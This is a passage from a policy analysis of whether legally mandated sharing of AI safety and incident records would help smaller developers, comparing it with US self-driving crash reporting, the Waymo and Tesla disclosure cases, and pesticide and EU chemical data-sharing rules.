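The three newest companies have the three lowest scores, as one would expect if developers learn safety through experience. But size and age explain the rest of the ranking poorly. Alibaba is a very large company and scores below 1, while Anthropic is younger than Z.ai and ranks first. xAI can afford a large safety team, yet the reviewers found no evidence that it had a meaningful one. With only nine companies, it is also hard to separate the effect of age from those of nationality, leadership and willingness to publish.

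A lack of records seems to explain only a little of the gap. The index found no mention of biological or cyber risk tests for the latest models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Mistral, although the leaders describe such tests in the public reports that accompany their models. Z.ai had run one of these tests, CyberGym, which measures whether a model can reproduce flaws in real software and which Anthropic uses to judge risk. Z.ai published its GLM-5 model's score of 43.2%, but the index notes that this was not part of a risk assessment. Z.ai had the test and the means to run it, so it presumably lacked a reason to use the result to assess risk.

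Several of the lowest grades are also for work that requires no secret knowledge. Any company can publish a safety framework or a whistleblower protection policy after reading its competitors' versions.

What a company's leaders believe may matter more. In February 2026 Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, called extreme AI risks "science fiction" and said the real danger was AI's influence on how people think and vote, according to Ta Nea's *«Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη θα καθορίζει τον τρόπο που ψηφίζουμε»* (2026). A developer whose chief executive holds this view is unlikely to start testing for biological weapons because it receives a rival's test results under a sharing law. But he also told France Inter in October that the recent incidents with AI agents came from faults in design and supervision, according to ABC Color. If he is right, records of those incidents should interest Mistral, because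 a company can leave a network connection open whatever it thinks about losing control of AI.

The scores also partly reflect how much a company discloses, because the Future of Life Institute relies mainly on public information and acknowledges that it can't easily tell poor disclosure from poor practice. Mistral, DeepSeek, Alibaba and xAI did not answer its survey. Z.ai did, and claimed to have all five listed elements of emergency response, including a tested ability to withdraw a model worldwide within 12 hours and a round-the-clock duty roster. Nobody has verified these claims, but they suggest that a company with a low grade may do more than it publishes. Chinese developers may also make fewer public promises because they deal with their regulators directly.

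Better records could still help a follower that tests its models badly. Getting a model to show its full ability takes skill, and a developer that does it poorly may conclude that a dangerous model is harmless. One reviewer criticised xAI for this weakness. Anthropic and other leading developers test versions of their models that don't refuse harmful requests, and give those versions tools and time to work through a problem. Public reports outline these methods, but a full evaluation record would let another developer repeat them. Sharing would not fill gaps in the leaders' own testing. The reviewers found that none of the nine companies had run a trial on its flagship model to measure how much it helps people do harm, so none would have such a record to share.

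### Catching up without the records

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are a more direct test of whether missing safety records keep developers from the frontier. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed models by only about three months on average. Several of these open-weight models come from companies that rank near the bottom of the safety index and don't belong to the Frontier Model Forum. These companies reached high capability quickly without access to the incumbents' confidential safety records.

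Individual developers vary a good deal around the average. DeepSeek had no model in the top ten of the Arena leaderboard in April 2026, when the Future of Life Institute chose its companies, though it released a new model soon afterwards. Benchmarks may also overstate the ability of a follower that trains with them in mind, and some followers may have caught up partly by distilling the leaders' models. None of this suggests that a lack of safety records held any developer back.

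According to DCNews, the German search engine Ecosia switched from Mistral's models to Chinese ones, and its chief executive said the change halved Ecosia's costs and improved performance. Mistral lost this customer on price and quality, so an incident record from Anthropic would not have helped Mistral much.

This evidence concerns capability, but a developer also needs customers who trust its product. A hospital or bank may reject a cheap, capable model if nobody can show how it behaves when something goes wrong. Having to prove safety could therefore be a barrier to those markets even for a developer that can train a good model. Shared records might help it prepare for customers' questions and avoid embarrassing mistakes, but it would still have to earn its own reputation.

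Open-weight developers also need earlier warnings. OpenAI can change a model on its own servers when it discovers a fault, but Mistral can't recall copies people have already downloaded. A record that arrives a month after release is therefore less useful to Mistral than to OpenAI. Some useful material is already public. Before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss, OpenAI gave it extra training in biology and cyberattacks to estimate the most harm someone could do by misusing it, and published the findings.

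### What Mistral, Cohere and the trade groups say

Mistral's public position is mostly hostile to the incumbents' safety proposals. It and other European companies accused their US rivals of using safety concerns to entrench their dominance (Loeve, Howcroft and Ersen, 2026, *Europe’s AI firms, playing catch-up, challenge US calls for slowdown*, Reuters). Mensch later said that the American debate had served as a cover for his rivals' "negligence" and that Mistral would not slow down (Constantin, 2026, *'A cover for the negligence'*). He sees the main risk as two or three companies controlling the technology.

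Cohere, a Canadian developer that sells mainly to businesses, is wary of coordination among developers on safety. *Silicon Valley shouldn't self-regulate on AI safety, Cohere CEO says* (Karadeglia and Lord, 2026) reports that Cohere's chief executive, Aidan Gomez, considers the risks real and wants the public and governments to find solutions in consultation with industry. He said Anthropic's request for looser antitrust rules should raise red flags.

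Gomez and Mensch objected to slowdowns and to rules written by a few large companies, and neither objection applies directly to mandated sharing. A law that gave Cohere its rivals' incident records would fit Gomez's preference for public rules. Mensch might accept it because it would take something from the companies he accuses of negligence. But neither statement shows that their companies want such records or would pay for them, and both companies might object strongly to handing over their own. They have accepted some reporting in Europe, where both signed the Code of Practice in 2025.

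Smaller developers have some reason to suspect the incumbents. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had been discussing safety for weeks by mid-September and were working on a standards body for the industry, according to Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been discussing AI safety and risks*. Smaller developers may have no say in that body's standards.

Trade groups also speak for small firms, though less directly. Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that Matt Schruers, head of the Computer and Communications Industry Association, argued in December that inconsistent state rules burden smaller businesses most and could drive some services out of particular states. NetChoice, another technology association, objected in June that audits and data-sharing requirements in a draft federal bill could endanger entrepreneurs'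 trade secrets. Both associations have some of the largest technology companies as members, and those companies would also welcome lighter rules.

### A fixed cost for firms of different sizes

Small firms' complaints about reporting duties have a sound economic basis. A developer that must report incidents within 72 hours needs staff who can quickly decide whether an event qualifies, systems that keep the relevant logs, and lawyers to check the report. It needs most of these whether it sells one model or ten. If they cost $10 million a year, a small developer would spend a larger share of its revenue on them than a large one would.

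| Developer's annual spending on AI | Reporting cost as a share |
|---|---|
| $50 million | 20% |
| $333 million | 3% |
| $3.3 billion | 0.3% |

The last two rows are the FRONTIER Act's spending thresholds for "large" and "very large" developers, averaged over the three years the bill counts. Some of the cost rises with a developer's size, because larger developers have more users and so more incidents to investigate. Smaller developers' disadvantage would therefore be less than the table suggests, though it would not disappear.

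Penalties can add to the cost. The bill's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation per day is the same for firms of any size. A developer with annual revenue of $20 million could be fined $30 million, a year and a half's revenue, for a single violation that lasted 30 days. A regulator would presumably ask for less, but the firm's insurers and investors would have to consider the worst case.

At the Justice Department's workshop, David George of Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in start-ups, argued that new agencies and compliance requirements always favour big technology companies over start-ups. He offered no measurement of this effect. The department listed which burdens would have it as a question for further study.

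The best measurement comes from a different industry. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, studied the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which authorities began to enforce on 25 May 2018. Throughout 2018 they repeatedly visited more than 27,000 websites, using a connection that appeared to be in France, and recorded which outside companies each site used to place advertisements, count visitors or host videos.

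One week after enforcement began, the number of links between websites and suppliers had fallen by 15%. Websites were more likely to keep the biggest suppliers, so an index of concentration among suppliers rose by 17% relative to its earlier level. Google and Facebook accounted for much of the increase.

| | One week after enforcement | End of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Use of all suppliers | −15% | Back to the earlier level |
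| Concentration among all suppliers | +17% | Back to the earlier level |
| Use of advertising suppliers | −24% | −6% |
| Concentration among advertising suppliers | +25.3% | +6.3% |

The overall effect lasted about seven months at most, but some of it persisted in advertising, which regulators watched most closely. The law may have done harm despite the recovery. Websites had been adding suppliers for years, so a return to the old level could still leave them with fewer than they would have had without the law. Regulators also fined nobody in this industry until late 2020, so websites may have relaxed their compliance. Johnson and colleagues did not observe prices, so they can't tell whether concentration made customers worse off.

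The GDPR study is limited evidence about fixed reporting costs, because the suppliers lost business when websites dropped them. The websites may have done so because a well-known supplier looked less risky legally or had a better product. A small supplier could comply fully and still lose customers. Lesser-known AI developers could also lose customers if banks or hospitals responded to a new safety law by buying only from developers they had heard of.

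Unlike a sharing mandate, the GDPR discouraged companies from passing personal data to one another, and Johnson and colleagues suggest that such limits can favour large firms. A duty to pass on incident records would add legal work but spread knowledge more widely, so it might increase concentration less than the GDPR did, or even reduce it. The study is a warning about how customers may react to compliance risk, but it does not estimate what would happen in AI.

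### Exempt firms and access to the records

Lawmakers usually address concerns about small firms with a size threshold. The draft federal bill that Obernolte and Trahan published in June 2026 put its main duties on developers with more than $500 million in revenue, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). If compliance cost $10 million, a company that had just passed the threshold would spend perhaps 2% of its revenue on it, a burden but one unlikely to persuade a growing developer to stay small.

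Thresholds based on computing power exempt a different group, developers that train their models with less of it. Mensch says Mistral trained its Large 4 model with a fraction of the computing power that some competitors used, and that it beats some leading Chinese models on certain tests. If training methods keep getting more efficient, a developer could approach the frontier while staying below the threshold. The exemption would then help an efficient entrant that competition policy should welcome, but it would also leave a capable model outside the reporting system.

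Customers may still ask developers that are exempt from the law for safety records. A bank that receives incident reports from four large developers may ask an exempt start-up for the same reports, and the start-up will have to prepare them or lose the sale. The experience of small web suppliers suggests that this pressure can matter a good deal, at least for a few months.

The bigger question for an entrant is whether an exemption from reporting would also deny it access to other developers' records. This question did not arise under the June draft, which sent accident reports to a government centre rather than to other developers. A sharing law would have to define who can read the records separately from who must contribute them. If it used one threshold for both, small developers would save the cost of reporting but have no access to the shared records, just as they are shut out of the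 Frontier Model Forum, and the exemption would widen the gap that the law was meant to close.

Giving exempt developers access without a duty to contribute invites free-riding, although it looks fairer to entrants. The pool would also contain few incidents from small developers, whose systems may fail in different ways. An exempt firm could instead file a short account only when it had a serious incident, without the permanent staff and audits required of a large firm. It would then get most of the benefit at a small fraction of the fixed cost. It would still need enough security to protect the records it received. That is a reasonable condition for access to attack methods, but it is excessive when the record only describes a simple mistake, such as a network connection left open.

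## Crash reports from self-driving car companies

Since 2021, US makers of automated driving systems have had to report crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which publishes much of what they send. Even a start-up that has never put a car on the road can read its rivals' published reports. That makes the scheme closer to mandated sharing than the laws and bills for frontier AI are. However, a published report contains far less than the company's own record of the same crash, and companies have gone to court to keep some of the most useful parts secret.

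### What companies must report

NHTSA sent its first Standing General Order to 108 companies, including carmakers, robotics firms and software developers, according to Inside Global Tech's *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Automated Vehicle Crash Reporting* (2021). The current version, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect in June 2025 and applies to manufacturers of vehicles and equipment, including prototypes, and to companies that operate self-driving vehicles. It has no exemption for small firms, so a robotics start-up has the same duties as General Motors or Nvidia.

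The order covers automated driving systems, which do all the driving in at least some conditions. It also covers Level 2 driver-assistance systems, which can steer, brake and accelerate but require a person to watch the road throughout. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) is a Level 2 system, despite its name.

A company must report a crash on a public road if the system was on at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until it ended. The deadline depends on the damage and the kind of system. If a crash fits more than one row below, the strictest deadline applies.

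| What happened | Automated driving system | Level 2 system |
|---|---|---|
| Someone died or went to hospital, an air bag deployed, or a vehicle hit a pedestrian or cyclist | 5 days | 5 days |
| A tow truck removed a vehicle | 5 days | No report |
| Property damage probably exceeded $1,000 | 15th of the following month | No report |
| Damage was smaller, but the company's vehicle hit something or was the only one involved | 15th of the following month | No report |

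The time limit for reporting starts when the company receives any information about the crash, including a news story or an unproven claim in a lawsuit. A company need not report a crash that it knows about only from another company's report, so NHTSA has at least considered that companies might read one another's reports. A late or false report can bring a penalty of up to $27,874 per violation per day, about 3% of the maximum in the FRONTIER Act.

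NHTSA's 2021 order gave companies one day to report a serious crash and required an update on the tenth day, according to Hogan Lovells' *NHTSA issues Standing General Order requiring incident reporting for ADS and ADAS* (2021). *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Reporting ADS- and ADAS-Involved Crashes* (Walters and Watkins, 2023) describes a later amendment that added a five-day deadline for less serious crashes. The 2025 version extended the deadline for serious crashes to five days. It also stopped requiring reports of some Level 2 crashes, which Hawkins, in *Trump updates Biden's robo-car crash reporting rule to benefit Tesla*, presents as a favour to Tesla, the company with the most Level 2 cars on the road.

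The extra days probably matter little to a rival that wants to learn from the reports, because redesigning a driving system takes much longer. The missing Level 2 crashes matter more. A crash into a ditch that hurts no one and doesn't set off an air bag may reveal the same fault as a fatal crash, but companies no longer have to report it to NHTSA.

The 2025 order runs for three years. In 2026 NHTSA asked for government approval to keep collecting the reports (*Information Collection Request Supporting Statements*).

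NHTSA intends to publish everything on the form except three fields that a company may claim are confidential:

- the version of the automated system;
- whether the vehicle was within its operational design domain, meaning the conditions in which the system is designed to work;
- the narrative, in which the company describes what happened.

The company must justify each confidentiality claim and, in the narrative, mark the exact words it wants to withhold. NHTSA reasons that most of the remaining information is already available from police forces and crash databases. Competitors may therefore learn little from the published part of a report that they couldn't have found elsewhere. They would usually need the narrative to learn why the crash happened.

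### Waymo's permit application

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, fought an early court case over what competitors may read. The case concerned its application to California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) for a permit to deploy its cars, not its crash reports. In October 2021 the DMV told Waymo that someone had requested the records under the state's public-records law. Waymo supplied a redacted copy, and the requester, whose identity is not public, challenged the redactions. Waymo then released more of the text but withheld the rest. Waymo sued after the DMV said it would disclose everything unless a court stopped it.

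The withheld passages described how Waymo's cars carry out basic driving tasks and work with its support staff. Waymo said the passages drew on years of experience and that releasing them would give competitors confidential information about how it designs and runs its vehicles, according to the Superior Court of California's *Waymo LLC v. California Department of Motor Vehicles* (2022). The judge granted a preliminary injunction, which blocked disclosure while the case continued. She found Waymo very likely to win because trade secrets are exempt from disclosure unless secrecy would conceal fraud or cause injustice, and she had no evidence of either.

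However, the DMV did not oppose the injunction and the requester never appeared in court, so the ruling gives little indication of how a judge would weigh a competitor's or the public's need for a particular safety lesson. It still gave other companies a method to copy, as the title of O'Hagan Meyer's *Superior Court Decision Provides Roadmap for Protecting Trade Secret Information* (2022) suggests.

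Waymo also argued, according to The Verge, that companies thinking of deploying self-driving cars in California would not invest if the state had a record of releasing trade secrets. That could be true of a start-up whose main asset is a new way of driving, but a start-up with few secrets might gain much more from reading Waymo's procedures than it lost by disclosing its own. The court did not test Waymo's prediction about how other companies would behave.

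### Tesla and the three confidential fields

The *Washington Post* sued NHTSA in 2024 for details of crashes involving driver-assistance systems, and Tesla opposed their release. Electrek reported that Tesla, unlike other carmakers, had redacted most of its crash data. The other companies' openness suggests that a company can disclose this data without ruining its business, though companies with fewer crashes have less to lose.

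In June 2025, Tesla told a court that rivals could use its self-driving crash data to "assess the efficacy" of its hardware and software, according to The Drive's *Elon Musk's Tesla Cries Competitive Harm Over Self-Driving Crash Data Disclosure*. With version numbers, rivals could compare successive releases and might count the crashes linked to each system (Engadget's *Tesla is trying to stop certain self-driving crash data becoming public*).

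Waymo feared that rivals would copy its methods, whereas Tesla was worried partly that they would find out how well its product worked. If a new version crashes more often than the old one, publishing this may reduce Tesla's sales, but it would also give buyers better information, which is normally a goal of competition policy. Tesla's stronger argument is that comparing successive versions shows how fast the company is improving and which changes worked. That could help rivals' engineers without helping car buyers much.

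A federal judge decided most of the case in Tesla's favour in 2026. Mealey's *Partial Judgment Granted To Tesla In FOIA Dispute Over Vehicle Safety Records* (2026) reports that the version data and the narratives qualified as confidential because releasing them would cause competitive harm. The judge could not conclude that NHTSA had shown such harm for the third field, operational design domain. The difference seems reasonable, since that field records only whether the car was operating in its intended conditions. But the ruling keeps the narratives confidential, and other developers could learn more from those than from the other two fields.

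Rivals can't count on public-records requests to get the missing information quickly. The *Post* waited about two years for this partial ruling. In another case over Tesla records, filed in 2022, the plaintiff argued that NHTSA had lost the right to withhold documents by ruling too slowly on Tesla's confidentiality requests. A judge rejected that argument in September 2025, according to the Department of Justice's *Greenspan v. DOT* (2025). The Constitution's protection of property may also limit what the government can disclose, a question that pesticide makers took to the Supreme Court.

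### Why engineers keep safety data private

For *My Precious Crash Data*, Sandhaus, Hwang and colleagues (2025) interviewed twelve people from twelve organisations that work on self-driving cars. Six worked for traditional carmakers or their suppliers and six for specialist organisations, mostly technology companies. The video interviews took place in 2023 and lasted 50 to 90 minutes each. They covered how each person used crash and near-crash data, what they thought of sharing it, and what they would like to change. The researchers then grouped the answers into themes.

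None of the twelve reported using outside safety-critical data to design vehicles. Most used public datasets for other purposes, such as training staff or comparing algorithms. All twelve still saw benefits in sharing. One complained that many companies' cars drove around the San Francisco Bay Area repeatedly collecting the same data.

The interviewees did not regard privacy or the size of the files as the main obstacle. Companies already blur faces and have ways to reduce the amount of data they store. They were more worried about what a competitor could work out from the records:

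- which events the company treats as dangerous, and how it finds them;
- how it builds and trains its models, sometimes including unreleased prototypes;
- where its cars still fail;
- who might be legally responsible for a crash.

One engineer gave an example of the first kind of knowledge. A cyclist or motorcyclist hit by a car is likely to end up lying on the ground, so his team searched its recordings for people lying on the ground. The idea is obvious once someone has thought of it, but it lets a company find rare collisions in a huge amount of ordinary driving footage. Several interviewees said that finding the right problem often took more time and money than solving it.

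The work can also require many people. One interviewee's company had 600 to 700 people in its labelling department, all in the United States. If each cost $80,000 a year, an invented but plausible figure, the department would cost roughly $50 million a year. A company that had to give away the results might well label less data. The interviews help explain why firms would resist a legal duty to share, but they can't show how much less firms would invest under one.

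The study also has limits. The researchers found interviewees through their professional networks because companies' protectiveness of their intellectual property made open recruitment difficult. The people who agreed may have been unusually willing to talk, and Sandhaus and colleagues acknowledge that the sample reflects a Western view. Outside data could also be useful even though the interviewees' work lacked it. Public records may have contained too little information to help them, and a company's safety managers or lawyers might read crash reports that its design engineers ignore.

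### Short reports and data for training

A company involved in a crash may have several records of it, each of which would be worth something different to a competitor.

| Record | What it contains | Who normally has it | Main use to a rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published report | Severity, damage, the car's movement before the crash | Anyone | Spotting broad patterns |
| Narrative | The company's account of what happened | NHTSA, and the public unless it is confidential | Learning the likely cause |
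| Investigation file | Technical data and the company's analysis | NHTSA and the company | Seeing how the system failed |
| Sensor recording | Images, distances and movement over time | The company | Recreating the scene |
| Labelled dataset | Many selected recordings with objects and events marked | The company | Training and testing a model |

Suppose a self-driving car hits a cyclist at dusk. The published report might include the fact that the car was turning left and the cyclist went to hospital. The narrative might add that the car detected the cyclist late because of sun glare. A rival could then test its own cars in similar light, but it couldn't train a model on either document. For that, it would need recordings of this and other difficult scenes, with labels marking where the cyclist was.

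Sandhaus and colleagues point out that even the most comprehensive public crash datasets lack exact times and detailed records of movement. They also cite a study in which object-detection models with too few unusual cases in their training data scored only 12.8% on a measure of how many objects they found. An entrant's small fleet would take longest to collect these unusual cases. Sharing raw data could therefore help an entrant more than publishing reports does, but it would also give away much more of the incumbent's investment. An entrant that received unlabelled recordings would still have a good deal of work to do, particularly if its cars used different sensors.

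Investigation files make some technical information public, but companies can ask to keep other parts confidential. After companies reported four crashes in poor visibility involving Tesla's FSD, NHTSA opened an investigation into whether there had been similar crashes and whether Tesla had changed the software. NHTSA's *Investigation* publicly explains that FSD relies only on cameras to detect the road ahead. A competitor deciding whether to add radar could learn something from that without seeing Tesla's recordings. In its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2026), Tesla asked NHTSA to protect all the marked information in its answers about eight reported incidents. In another letter in the same investigation, Tesla said such a submission would reveal what its software can do, which data its cars collect and how it investigates failures. The interviewees described much the same worries.

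Sandhaus and colleagues propose ways to share the safety lesson while protecting the model. Companies could add dangerous scenes to a common simulator, where each would test its own software. The cyclist scene would specify the road, the light and everyone's movements, but not how the first company's car tried to avoid the collision. Universities could also act as intermediaries, and several interviewees said they would be more willing to share with academics than with competitors. The researchers also mention aviation's non-punitive reporting as an example to follow.

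The simulator would only partly solve the problem, because engineers regard knowing which scenes to test as part of their competitive advantage. A company might contribute a well-known scene and withhold one it had spent six months discovering. The law would have to specify which scenes companies must contribute, or require that they be paid for useful ones.

For language model developers, the equivalent of a car's sensor recording is a full transcript of what an agent read and did. A rival may find a transcript easier to use than a sensor recording, since it doesn't depend on where cameras were mounted. The Irregular incidents showed that a short narrative can convey most of the lesson when the fault is in the test set-up, but less when it is in the model's behaviour.

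### Whether the reports affect competition

The interviews and court cases do not show whether NHTSA's published reports helped any company enter the market, changed investment or lowered prices. Sandhaus and colleagues asked about engineers' work and attitudes, while the judges considered the harm that disclosure might do in future. Comparing the number of companies before and after 2021 would not settle the question. The self-driving developer Argo AI closed, Waymo laid off staff, and General Motors' Cruise cut its fleet after incidents. Crash reports, technical delays and a shortage of money may each have contributed to some of these troubles.

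The reports could also mislead customers and investors, because the order asks about individual crashes and not about the total distance a company's vehicles drive. Take two imaginary companies:

| | Reported crashes | Miles driven | Crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incumbent | 100 | 50 million | 2 |
| Entrant | 10 | 1 million | 10 |

A reader who saw only the first column would think the entrant's cars were ten times safer, although they crash five times as often per mile. Leaving out the mileage would therefore help the entrant at the incumbent's expense. If the entrant's cars were safer, the reader might still choose them but would not know how much safer they were. The same problem weakens Tesla's argument about version numbers, because a rival that counted the crashes for each version would also need to know how far customers had driven with it.

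Crash counts can be misleading. A company that monitors its cars closely will hear about more crashes than one that waits for customers to complain, so it may have to report more. Two companies can report the same crash if they have materially different information about it. NHTSA has also found that some companies misclassified Level 2 systems as automated driving systems, or the reverse, and is working with them to correct the records.

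A sharing law for AI developers would face the same problem. Ten incidents in a thousand agent tasks are much more worrying than ten in a billion, but rivals could use a developer's total number of tasks to judge how much business it has. The law could require broad ranges instead of exact totals, or have an intermediary calculate the rates. Neither would be necessary for a record meant only to explain a fault.

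## Safety test data for pesticides and chemicals

Before a company can sell a pesticide in the United States, it must register the product with the Environmental Protection Agency and submit studies of its effects on people, wildlife and the environment. These studies can cost millions of dollars. After some years, a rival whose product has the same active ingredient may rely on the first company's studies if it offers to pay for them. The European Union has comparable rules for industrial chemicals, and both systems require a company that uses another's studies to pay part of the cost of producing them. These rules affect market entry more directly than published crash reports do, because a newcomer can't sell its product without the data.

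### How the US pesticide law works

The Federal Insecticide, Fungicide, and Rodenticide Act treats a study differently depending on its age and purpose. EPA's *Pesticide Registration Manual* (2021) describes three categories of studies.

| Category | Typical study | When a rival may rely on it |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusive use | Supports the first registration of a new active ingredient | Only with the owner's written permission, until 10 years after that registration |
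| Compensable | Is no longer exclusive, or was never exclusive | After offering to pay, until 15 years after the owner submitted the study |
| All other data | Older studies, published research, government studies | Freely |

The two periods start on different dates. Suppose a company submits a study in January 2010 and EPA registers the product in January 2012. The company has exclusive use of the study until January 2022. From then until January 2025, rivals can use it if they offer to pay, and after that it is free. If registration had taken five years instead of two, both periods would have ended in January 2025 and the company would never have had to share the study for payment. A company can also extend its exclusive use by one year for every three "minor uses" it registers for the product, up to a total of three years.

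Later studies extend how long an entrant must pay. If the same company submitted another study in 2020 to keep its registration, rivals relying on that study would owe compensation until 2035.

An entrant can cite every relevant study in EPA's files, or list the requirements for its product and meet each one with a particular study. If it relies on compensable data, the process runs as follows:

1. The entrant offers to pay the owner of each study and tells it the name and active ingredients of the planned product.
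2. EPA considers the studies and may register the product before the companies have settled the price.
3. If the companies have agreed on neither a price nor a way to reach one within 90 days, either can ask a federal mediation service to appoint an arbitrator.
4. The arbitrator sets the price, and the companies split the arbitrator's fee equally. Courts can review the decision only for fraud or other misconduct.
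5. If the entrant won't take part or won't pay, the owner can ask EPA to cancel the registration. An owner that refuses to take part loses its right to payment.

This order helps the entrant, because an incumbent can't keep it off the market by haggling. But the incumbent learns what its new competitor plans to sell, and the entrant may have to start selling without knowing how much it owes.

The law has no formula for the price. If a study cost $2 million and one entrant uses it, the entrant might owe half the cost, a share based on its expected sales, or the full $2 million it saved by not repeating the work. The last figure would leave the barrier to entry almost as high as before. An article in the *Columbia Journal of Environmental Law* cites a report of "sharply divergent opinions" on compensation at a pesticide industry meeting in September 1985. Two months earlier, the Supreme Court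 had upheld the use of binding arbitration to set the price, according to ELR's *Thomas v. Union Carbide Agric. Prods. Co* (1985). A federal court later held that a company can go to court to collect an arbitrator's award (ELR's *Cheminova A/S v. Griffin L.L.C* (2002)).

A company can avoid some of these costs by buying its active ingredient from a registered producer. Under the "formulators' exemption", it generally doesn't need its own data on that ingredient, but it may then depend on a competitor for supplies.

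An entrant can rely on an incumbent's study without seeing it, because only EPA needs to consider it. A separate section of the law opens most health and safety data to the public, except for details such as manufacturing processes. Someone who obtains a study this way still can't use it to register a product without following the rules on permission and payment. EPA also can't give the data to representatives of foreign or multinational pesticide companies unless the owner agrees.

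### A trade-secret exception that blocked sharing

In 1972 Congress first required companies to share pesticide data in exchange for payment. But the law let them designate material as trade secrets, which EPA could not use to support a rival's application without the owner's consent. EPA thought this exception covered little more than formulas and manufacturing processes. Companies sued, and several courts ruled that health, safety and environmental data could be trade secrets too. The rulings kept EPA from using much of the data for later applicants. In 1978 Congress replaced the exception with the fixed periods of exclusive use and compensation.

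An AI sharing law could fail in the same way if it copied the trade-secret exceptions in SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act without saying which records developers must share even if they contain trade secrets. Developers could then argue that nearly every useful evaluation method is a trade secret.

### Monsanto's case

Monsanto, a large chemical company, challenged the 1978 rules. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co* (1984) records that the company had spent more than $23.6 million on the health, safety and environmental data it had submitted. Developing a pesticide cost $5 million to $15 million a year for several years, and a company could wait 14 to 22 years for any return. The average company tested 20,000 chemicals for every one it brought to market. The industry was concentrated. About 400 firms were registered to produce active ingredients in 1977, but the ten largest made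 an estimated 75% of US pesticides.

Under the US Constitution, the government may take private property only for public use and with just compensation. A lower court had found that the rules gave Monsanto's competitors "a free ride at Monsanto's expense", and it barred EPA from applying them. The Supreme Court overturned that decision, though it agreed that data that counted as trade secrets under the law of Missouri, where Monsanto was based, were property protected by the Constitution. Whether using the data was a "taking" depended mainly on what Monsanto could reasonably have expected when it submitted them.

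| When Monsanto submitted the data | What the law promised then | Is later use or disclosure a taking? |
|---|---|---|
| Before 22 October 1972 | No specific promise of confidentiality | No |
| 22 October 1972 to 30 September 1978 | Confidentiality and exclusive use for trade secrets | Possibly |
| After 30 September 1978 | Limited exclusive use, then compensation | No |

To claim compensation from the government for data from the middle period, Monsanto would have to show that the data were trade secrets and that it had designated them as such, that EPA's action broke the law's promise, and that arbitration had not covered the loss in their market value. Even then, it could not stop EPA from using the data. Companies that submitted data after 1978 knew the terms and got the right to sell a pesticide in return. The Court noted that Monsanto had gone on expanding its research and submitting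 data under the new rules. This is some evidence that sharing need not stop firms from testing, but it comes from a system that first gave them ten years of exclusive use.

Monsanto also argued that the rules took its property for the private benefit of its competitors. The Court accepted that later applicants would benefit most directly, but held that promoting competition was a legitimate public purpose. Congress had wanted to avoid duplicate research, bring products to market sooner and remove "a significant barrier to entry". Monsanto said Congress had misunderstood the industry's barriers and that the rules would raise them. The Court left that argument to Congress, because it needed to decide only whether Congress could rationally have expected the rules to help.

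The Court said in a footnote that a trade secret's value lies in the advantage it gives a company over its competitors. A company therefore has no claim for lost sales if disclosure reveals that its pesticide has harmful side effects and customers stop buying it. By the same reasoning, Tesla would have no claim for sales it lost because its crash data discouraged buyers.

Justice O'Connor disagreed with part of the decision. She thought publishing data from before 1972 would be a taking, because companies then had good reason to expect secrecy. She also distinguished publication from use inside EPA, because internal use might weaken Monsanto's position in the United States but would not affect its foreign markets.

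The decision suggests that lawmakers should decide who will see AI safety records before the government starts collecting them. If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act and several years later opened the Act's confidential incident reports to competitors, developers could claim that they had filed the reports under a promise of secrecy, and the government might owe them compensation. Developers would have a much weaker claim over records they filed after a sharing law had taken effect.

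### Joint registration in the EU

Under REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation, any company that makes or imports more than one tonne of a substance a year must register it with the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA). Under the principle of "one substance, one registration", companies that register the same substance submit most of the safety data together. One company, the lead registrant, files the joint part, and the others each add information about themselves and their use of the substance. Latecomers usually buy a "letter of access", which lets them refer to the joint file.

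REACH requires companies to share studies on vertebrate animals so that nobody repeats them. A company that needs no such tests may file its own information separately. REACH has no equivalent to the pesticide law's ten years of exclusive use, so a newcomer can ask for the data as soon as it needs to register. The newcomer must pay a share of the cost, but the data become free to use 12 years after they are registered.

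Many of these substances had been on the market for decades before companies had to register them. The deadlines were in 2010, 2013 and 2018, starting with the largest volumes. The companies that registered first therefore set many of the prices for test data that smaller producers later had to pay.

### What small firms paid

The original law required only that cost sharing be fair, transparent and non-discriminatory. *Monitoring the Impacts of REACH on Innovation, Competitiveness and SMEs* (2015), a consultants' report for the European Commission, concluded that some of the cost-sharing rules companies used in 2010 were unfair and discriminatory.

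In their example, a group of five companies spends €200,000 on a joint registration, including €110,000 for administration. In one common arrangement, companies split administrative costs equally. The table shows how this affects four of the five, with the cost per kilogram calculated from one year's volume.

| Company's annual volume | Share of administrative costs | Cost per kilogram |
|---|---|---|
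| 2,000 tonnes | €22,000 | €0.01 |
| 200 tonnes | €22,000 | €0.11 |
| 20 tonnes | €22,000 | €1.10 |
| 2 tonnes | €22,000 | €11.00 |

Another arrangement in the study splits 5% of all costs equally and divides the rest according to the volume band in which each company registers. By a rough calculation, the smallest company would pay about €2,100 in total, and the two largest about €92,000 each. Both arrangements could be considered fair because each applies the same rule to every company, but the choice between them could determine whether a small company stays in the market.

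Other practices also favoured established firms. Some groups priced old studies as though they had commissioned them for the registration. A corporate group with several subsidiaries could often buy one letter of access for all of them. Some consortia of active registrants required newcomers to join before buying access. Among the companies surveyed, 31% of small and medium-sized ones and 14% of large ones saw no benefit in consortium membership except that it was required to take part in preparing the file.

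Companies could opt out of joint registration for certain reasons, and the consultants asked 46 companies that had opted out why they did. Of the smaller companies, 43% were worried about sharing commercially sensitive information, compared with 26% of the large ones. The large companies more often said that joint submission would be disproportionately expensive. The sample is tiny, and some of the companies had misunderstood what opting out meant.

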